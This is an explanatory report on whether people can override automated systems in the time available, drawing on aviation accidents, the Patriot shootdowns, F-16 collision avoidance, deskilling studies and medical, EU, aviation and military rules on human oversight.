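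Most of the research on over-reliance has not involved experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. The remedies tested improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. In 20 of the 22 studies, people answered before seeing the advice in at least some conditions, so much of the over-reliance in this literature occurred despite that safeguard.

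The studies described here leave large gaps for urgent work:

| Remedy | Who has tried it | Under time pressure? | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Mostly volunteers; also doctors with written cases | Volunteers only | A full unaided judgment |
| Criticizing the user's plan | No direct test against ordinary advice | No | Stating the plan and reading any objection |
| Explanations | Volunteers, radiologists and hospital clinicians | No strict limit for the experts | No significant change in reading time for marked scans |
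| Enforced pause | No direct test | No | The length of the pause |
| Updated confidence | Instructor pilots and volunteers | Pilots, in simulated flight | A glance at the display |
| Record on similar cases | Volunteers | No | Reading one more figure |
| Displays based on expert decisions | Naval officers | Yes | No measured delay; fewer spoken requests for information |

Of the remedies in the table, only updated confidence reduced errors among experts using an imperfect aid under time pressure, and the evidence comes from 30 pilots and one kind of emergency. A useful next experiment would test status and command displays, each with and without updated confidence, and include a group with no aid. It would also need cases in which the system was confident and wrong, because a confidence score makes those mistakes harder to catch.

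## When can a person override a machine in the time available?

An expert who spots a confident mistake still has to stop the machine before it does harm. The person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose to intervene and act, early enough for the action to take effect. Override is possible only if

*n* + *d* + *c* + *a* + *e* ≤ *T*.

Here *T* is the time between the first sign of the mistake and the harm it would cause. The person needs time *n* to notice the mistake, *d* to diagnose it, *c* to choose a response and *a* to act. The action must begin at least *e* before the harm to work.

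Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour and has failed to detect a stationary lorry six seconds ahead. To avoid a collision, the driver has to start braking firmly about two seconds before the projected impact, which leaves four seconds to react. If the driver takes two seconds to notice the lorry, one to recognize the danger, and one to decide and reach the brake, the car just stops in time. A driver who is half a second slower hits the lorry at 54 kilometres an hour.

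These times are invented, but researchers have measured how quickly drivers take over from automation. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from under one second to almost 20. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. Some of the slower drivers were probably not hurrying, but a designer who allows only for the average driver will leave many people too little time.

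Most of these experiments also used an alarm to signal when drivers should take over, so drivers didn't have to notice the problem themselves. A machine that fails to detect its own error won't sound an alarm. Taking the wheel also doesn't mean that a driver is in full control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

### Collision-avoidance commands in airliners

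Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic, then, if a collision is likely, commands them to climb or descend. The equipment in the two aircraft coordinates these commands so that one climbs and the other descends. Pilots must follow the command even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. German investigators quoted by FlightGlobal said the design allows only this procedure.

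On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while a colleague rested. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
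|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts down as TCAS commands "climb" | TCAS commands "descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot starts down |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb command | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
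| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev crew had noticed the conflict between the two commands with 33 seconds left. The copilot, who had no official role on the flight, said that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying then briefly pulled back on the controls, but the controller repeated the order to descend and the descent steepened.

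The Boeing reached a descent of 1,500 feet a minute within about 14 seconds of its TCAS command. By a rough calculation, if the Tupolev crew had switched from descending to climbing as quickly after the copilot's remark, they would have had about 20 seconds to climb at that rate, enough to gain 500 feet. So they had time to act, but not to decide whether to obey TCAS or the controller. The controller couldn't help them decide, because he gave both orders before the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS command. He also told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left.

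A fixed rule makes the choice in advance. Crews will then obey wrong commands too, but a crew that makes an exception can't know what the other aircraft is about to do. In 2002 the rule wasn't clear enough. The BFU found that the regulations and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so disobedience alone doesn't explain the Tupolev crew's decision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

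On the 737 MAX, a system called MCAS moved the stabilizer, part of the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to flip two cutout switches, a step in the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

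Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize an unwanted movement and correct it immediately. The assumed response time was about four seconds, according to a CBS News report on the findings of a congressional investigation. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the four-second figure helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA about the simulator trial.

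A single slow response proves little about pilots in general, but a test pilot in a simulator would probably respond faster than an airline crew. The difference between four and ten seconds also mattered a great deal, because the first automatic movement in both of the later accidents lasted nine or ten seconds. A pilot who responded after four seconds would have faced less than half of that movement, while one who took ten would have faced all of it.

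NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing's testers moved the tail in the simulator but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the same fault also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

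Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. After the first movements, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though not fully in the last few. They had little time to diagnose the problem because they had to keep flying the aircraft, with a new push due five seconds after each correction.

A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain flipped the cutout switches, put them back and saw the problem return, then cut the system out again and flew on by hand. Override was therefore possible, and a quick experiment can speed up a diagnosis, but one crew's success doesn't show that most crews could have done the same.

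The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 with 157 people on board, also appear to have used the cutout switches. The switches stopped MCAS but did not make the aircraft safe, because they also disconnected the electric motor that pilots normally use to undo its work. The nose stayed heavy, and the crew had to keep pulling back. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

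The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger before assuming pilots will respond correctly. Applied to the time allowed for an override, this means timing ordinary crews who don't expect the failure, with all the alarms going off.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing three people.

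The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had few ways to check the classification:

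- **Electronic identification.** The battery sent the aircraft an encrypted query and got no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Other units.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
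- **The flight path.** It matched the computer's criteria for a missile, but those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were very broad.

A minute gave the crew enough time to think, but they had almost no independent evidence to check the computer's classification against. Their best check would have been to wait, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting is hard when a missile seems to be heading for you, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

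After this shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 instead.

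An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and the product of hindsight, and he has a good case. The officer could in principle have stopped the missile, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would fire it, and his screen showed a threat.

Patriot's mistaken shootdowns were rare relative to the number of friendly flights but common relative to the number of engagements. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 friendly flights. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, so 18 percent of them were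 against friendly aircraft. An operator could watch the system for weeks without seeing a mistake and still have good reason to doubt it when it identified a target.

Doubting the machine also carries risks. None of the nine ballistic missiles did any damage. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

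### A machine that acts last

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can override the pilot. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they are disoriented or because a hard turn has drained the blood from their brains. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital terrain map, and takes over if a crash is imminent. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

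*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, don't impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. They are free to switch the system off, and would do so if it interrupted them too early.

To find out when a takeover would be too early, the designers had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then measured the time between that moment and the last one at which the hardest possible pull-up would clear the terrain. According to Aviation Today (2018), an alert pilot would have reacted by about 1.5 seconds before that last moment. If the pilot still hasn't reacted, the system treats the situation as an emergency, so it takes over only when the pilot has almost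 no time left to act.

Because the system acts so late, the pilot has almost no time to override it. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of a 1998 prototype, reports that the test team at first let pilots override it at any time. But a pilot who moved the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. The team therefore blocked roll and yaw inputs during the recovery but still let the pilot pull up harder. To cancel the recovery, the pilot had to press a paddle switch on the stick or push with 19 pounds of force. This compromise is sensible because a confused pilot is unlikely to do either by accident. The operational version also has a pilot override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

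In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who passed out in a turn and dived from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet. His instructor called "Two recover" over the radio, but no warning could have worked because the student was unconscious. With less than four seconds left, the system pulled the jet out of the dive.

Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. These counts are estimates of what would have happened without the system, but an aircraft in a fast dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By a rough calculation, that is consistent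 with a failure rate between zero and about one in 560.

The counts don't cover changes in how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might take more risks because they expect the system to save them, or use its warning symbols to judge how low they can go.

Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than Patriot did. It predicts whether the aircraft will hit the ground from position, speed and terrain, all of which the aircraft can measure. Patriot had to determine whether a dot on a radar screen was an enemy, which depends on things radar can't detect. An unnecessary pull-up is also usually harmless, unlike an unnecessary missile launch. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* argues for considering the technology in airliners. Airliner designers would have to show what happens when the system's data are wrong, the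 condition under which MCAS failed.

### Do people override well?

Even a person who has time to override a machine can make its results worse. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and its supervisor catches 60 percent of these errors but also rejects 3 percent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the supervisor fixes 12 errors and introduces about 29. If all errors do equal harm, the machine would do better alone.

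Studies of real overrides give mixed results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a test to recommend job applicants. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90 percent of the judges in one bail system did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff at a US child-welfare hotline overrode risk scores more skilfully. A software fault had produced wrong scores for some families, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could see other information about the family, so they had a way to notice when a score didn't fit.

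None of these people had to decide in seconds, so the studies can't show how well a pilot or missile operator would do. Less time should make it harder to tell good outputs from bad, as it did for the people who looked for fake reviews with an AI's help. Information also seems to matter. The hotline staff had evidence that the software lacked, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little besides the software's conclusion.

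### Losing the skill to take over

People may also get worse at a task that a machine usually does for them. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without the AI.

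The drop is large enough to worry about, but lost skill may not be the cause. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, still below the earlier unaided rate. This suggests something else changed too, such as the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, though perhaps long enough to get used to waiting for the screen to highlight something.

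Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though many seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next navigation step and recognizing instrument failures. They could therefore still act quickly, but were slower or less reliable at diagnosis.

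Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that hand-flying skills can fade too. In their test of 126 airline pilots, long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two studies used different tasks and standards, so both may be right. Either way, practising only the physical part of a takeover would leave out the part the 747 pilots found hardest.

Skills can fade because of training as well as automation. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army later added incidents like the 2003 shootdowns to its training. But the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found in three successive user tests, the last reported in 2013,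 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

### When override is real

An override can fail at any step of the budget, so each step needs its own test.

| Step | Override is real if | It only assigns blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person is alert and the mistake produces a visible sign | The machine fails silently during hours of routine monitoring |
| Diagnose | The person has evidence that doesn't come from the machine | The only evidence is the machine's own conclusion |
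| Choose | Rules settle in advance whom to obey, and permit a reasonable override | Training rewards trust, and an inquiry later punishes it |
| Act | The control is within reach and does only what the person expects | An order to prepare can also fire a missile |
| Take effect | Stopping the machine leaves the person in a safe position | The person inherits a problem too large to fix in time |

The total also has to fit within *T*, with a margin, for a slow but competent user on a bad day. US policy has long required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that in practice people treat the requirement as met if someone is sitting at the console. That person may have a legal duty to supervise the machine but no real chance of stopping it.

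If a person would have too little time to override the machine, designers can move the human decision earlier. A commander can't check a ballistic missile track in the last few seconds, but can decide hours beforehand which areas need automatic protection and keep friendly aircraft out of them. The Tornado was following the published route back to its base, and the route's planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

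## What do regulators require of urgent decision aids and human override?

Regulators in medicine, aviation and defence generally want a person to be able to overrule an AI system, but few of their rules require proof that the person would have time to do so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead assumes that a hurried clinician can't check the software, so it regulates the software more strictly.

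### Medical software in the United States

In 2016 Congress exempted some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single test result.
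3. It gives a clinician recommendations, without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Time matters for the fourth criterion. The FDA's position is that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails it, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Such software is therefore a device, and its maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. The guidance gives pairs of examples that differ mainly in urgency:

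| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA treats the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

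Software that searches patient data for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is also a device. Software that reads scans is a device regardless of urgency, because it analyses images.

The 2022 version of the guidance excluded urgent software under the third criterion. Critics objected that the law doesn't mention urgency there. On 6 January 2026 the FDA moved this limit to the fourth criterion, which relates more clearly to reviewing a recommendation, and on 29 January it reissued the guidance to delete leftover wording. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent software has not changed.

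The revision relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected a list of options. It now says it won't enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This change doesn't apply to urgent software, which still fails the fourth criterion.

Covington also points out that the FDA has still not defined "time critical". The examples don't make the meaning clear, because they include software that predicts whether a heart failure patient will need to be hospitalized, which could be days away. A doctor with a day's warning might have plenty of time to review the reasons for the prediction. The agency seems to be judging how serious and how near the harm is, although its own argument depends on whether the clinician has enough time for that review.

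The classification also depends on the use the maker intends, but an emergency doctor with only two minutes can open a chatbot that its maker sells for unhurried research. The guidance doesn't address how chatbots for clinicians would meet the criteria.

According to the FDA, urgency increases automation bias because people have too little time to consider other information. Experiments on time pressure have less consistent results, but the FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on an increase in automation bias, because a clinician with no time to check a recommendation is a poor safeguard whether they accept or reject it.

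The guidance therefore doesn't call for evidence that a clinician can intervene in time. It shifts some of the checking from the clinician to the regulator, who has months to do it. Separate FDA guidance from 2016, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends testing some devices with representative users in realistic conditions. Such a test could show that clinicians override bad advice too slowly, but only if the maker includes bad advice and sets a realistic time limit.

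### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Among them are systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients, so the software that listened for cardiac arrests in Copenhagen would probably qualify. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

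- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it is behaving abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These powers cover most of what an override involves. The words "safe state" are useful because stopping a machine can leave a person with a problem they can't fix, as happened when the pilots used the cutout switches on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. But Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to use these powers. A dispatcher may be able to reverse a decision to send the only nearby ambulance elsewhere, but that helps little once the ambulance is 20 minutes away.

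The duty on automation bias is also modest, since it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias. Skitka's students and Qazi's AI-trained doctors had reason to be wary, but wrong advice still seems to have misled many of them. A hospital could regularly warn its staff about automation bias and still give them only ten seconds for each decision.

Article 14 mainly governs how the provider builds the system, while the employer decides how many cases each person handles. Article 26 requires employers and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no limit on their workload.

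Article 14 specifies how a person must check an output in only one situation, when a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for uses such as policing and border control if it would be disproportionate.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency dispatch, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

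High-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service that starts using an AI dispatcher in November 2027 could run it unchanged for almost three years before Article 14 applied.

Whether Article 14 will require evidence of timely intervention depends on how regulators read "effectively". A regulator could reasonably decide that oversight is not effective if it always comes too late, but another might accept a trained employee, a screen and a stop button as sufficient. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem, and testing for compliance as likely to be complex.

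### AI in European aviation

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is drafting these rules, sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, AI helps a person gather information or decide. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention.

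EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that they cover Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit them into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, the agency still described the specifications as a proposal. Existing safety rules continue to apply to aircraft that contain AI.

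In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It wants people to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts, and ways to override and recover. It suggests that authorities ask whether that role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and whether the maker's evidence covers abnormal conditions.

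These questions come closer than Article 14 to addressing whether a pilot could intervene in time. But they are only suggestions, and they don't specify what would count as a good answer. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS presumably looked realistic on paper too, so an authority would need to see measured response times.

EASA (2026), announcing draft guidance on Level 3 systems, explains that the person may be somewhere else or absent altogether. A designer then can't count on anyone on board to correct the machine, so the authority has to judge whether the machine is safe by itself. That test is demanding, but applying it is more honest than naming a supervisor who has no time to act.

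EASA would also relax its requirements for some AI tools that aviation organizations use, which may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Similarly, the FDA does not regulate software as a device if a clinician can review the reasoning behind its output. Both approaches make sense if people do the checking, but they also give companies a reason to exaggerate how much checking people will do.

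### Weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the Department of Defense sets its own policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgment hours earlier, by choosing where to put a weapon, what it may attack and when to switch it on.

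The directive is more specific about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves while an operator supervises, as Patriot does in automatic mode. Its definition of such weapons requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions. This limits how long stopping an engagement can take, but the directive doesn't give the limit in seconds. It also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand.

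The US military's written requirement for timely intervention is clearer than the AI Act's. But the directive doesn't explicitly require tests to measure how often operators stop a wrong engagement in time. Testing also protects people only if someone acts on the results, as the Pentagon's repeated findings about Patriot training showed.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, when the attacks are urgent or come in large numbers. Officials have been familiar with such defences for decades, and waiting for a person to approve each shot could lead to deaths. But the exemption removes a layer of review when an operator has the least time to correct a mistake. The FDA instead gives software more scrutiny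 when decisions are urgent.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The article also reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia resisted binding rules.

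An agreement to start drafting doesn't yet require anything of a weapon or its operator. The drafters could ask for evidence that an operator can stop a mistaken attack. Governments would probably agree more easily on a vague phrase like "appropriate" human judgment, but nobody could test a weapon against it.

### Can a duty of oversight create false assurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because officials can point to the person in charge. His argument should apply even more strongly when people must respond within seconds, which most government algorithms don't require.

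An invented example shows how false assurance could cause harm. A machine makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses. The regulator approves it because its maker says a supervisor will catch 90 percent of these mistakes, leaving one in 100,000. In practice the supervisor has three seconds and catches 20 percent. The true rate is one in 12,500, eight times what the regulator accepted. Without the supervisor, the regulator would have known the rate was one in 10,000 and might have refused approval or demanded a better machine.

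The supervisor may also take the blame, like the officer whom an Army inquiry wanted reprimanded after the second Patriot shootdown.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the law has safeguards besides the supervisor. The AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to address particularly the risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. Removing the duty wouldn't improve the system, and it could leave an employee who distrusts the output without clear authority to reject it. Some people use that authority well, like the child-welfare staff who were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong.

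The reply is a convincing defence of giving people the power to intervene, but it doesn't justify counting that power as protection before anyone has measured how well it works. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

Older law offers limited help with urgent cases. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* cites a researcher's advice that organizations can take cues from the EU's data protection law, which also provides for human intervention in some automated decisions. But review after the fact works for a refused loan, which a bank can reconsider a week later, and not for a missile launch.

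A regulator could test urgent oversight by having ordinary operators work a normal shift, introducing a simulated failure without warning, and recording whether they stop it before the simulated harm occurs. Even a small test could reveal seriously inadequate oversight. If only half of all operators could intervene in time, the chance that all ten operators in a test would succeed is about one in 1,000.

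Proving that an arrangement is reliable takes far more work. If 30 operators out of 30 succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent by the usual statistical standard. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 successes in a row. A manufacturer that can't afford such a test could sell its machine under a rule that doesn't count human intervention as a safeguard, provided the machine is safe enough without it.
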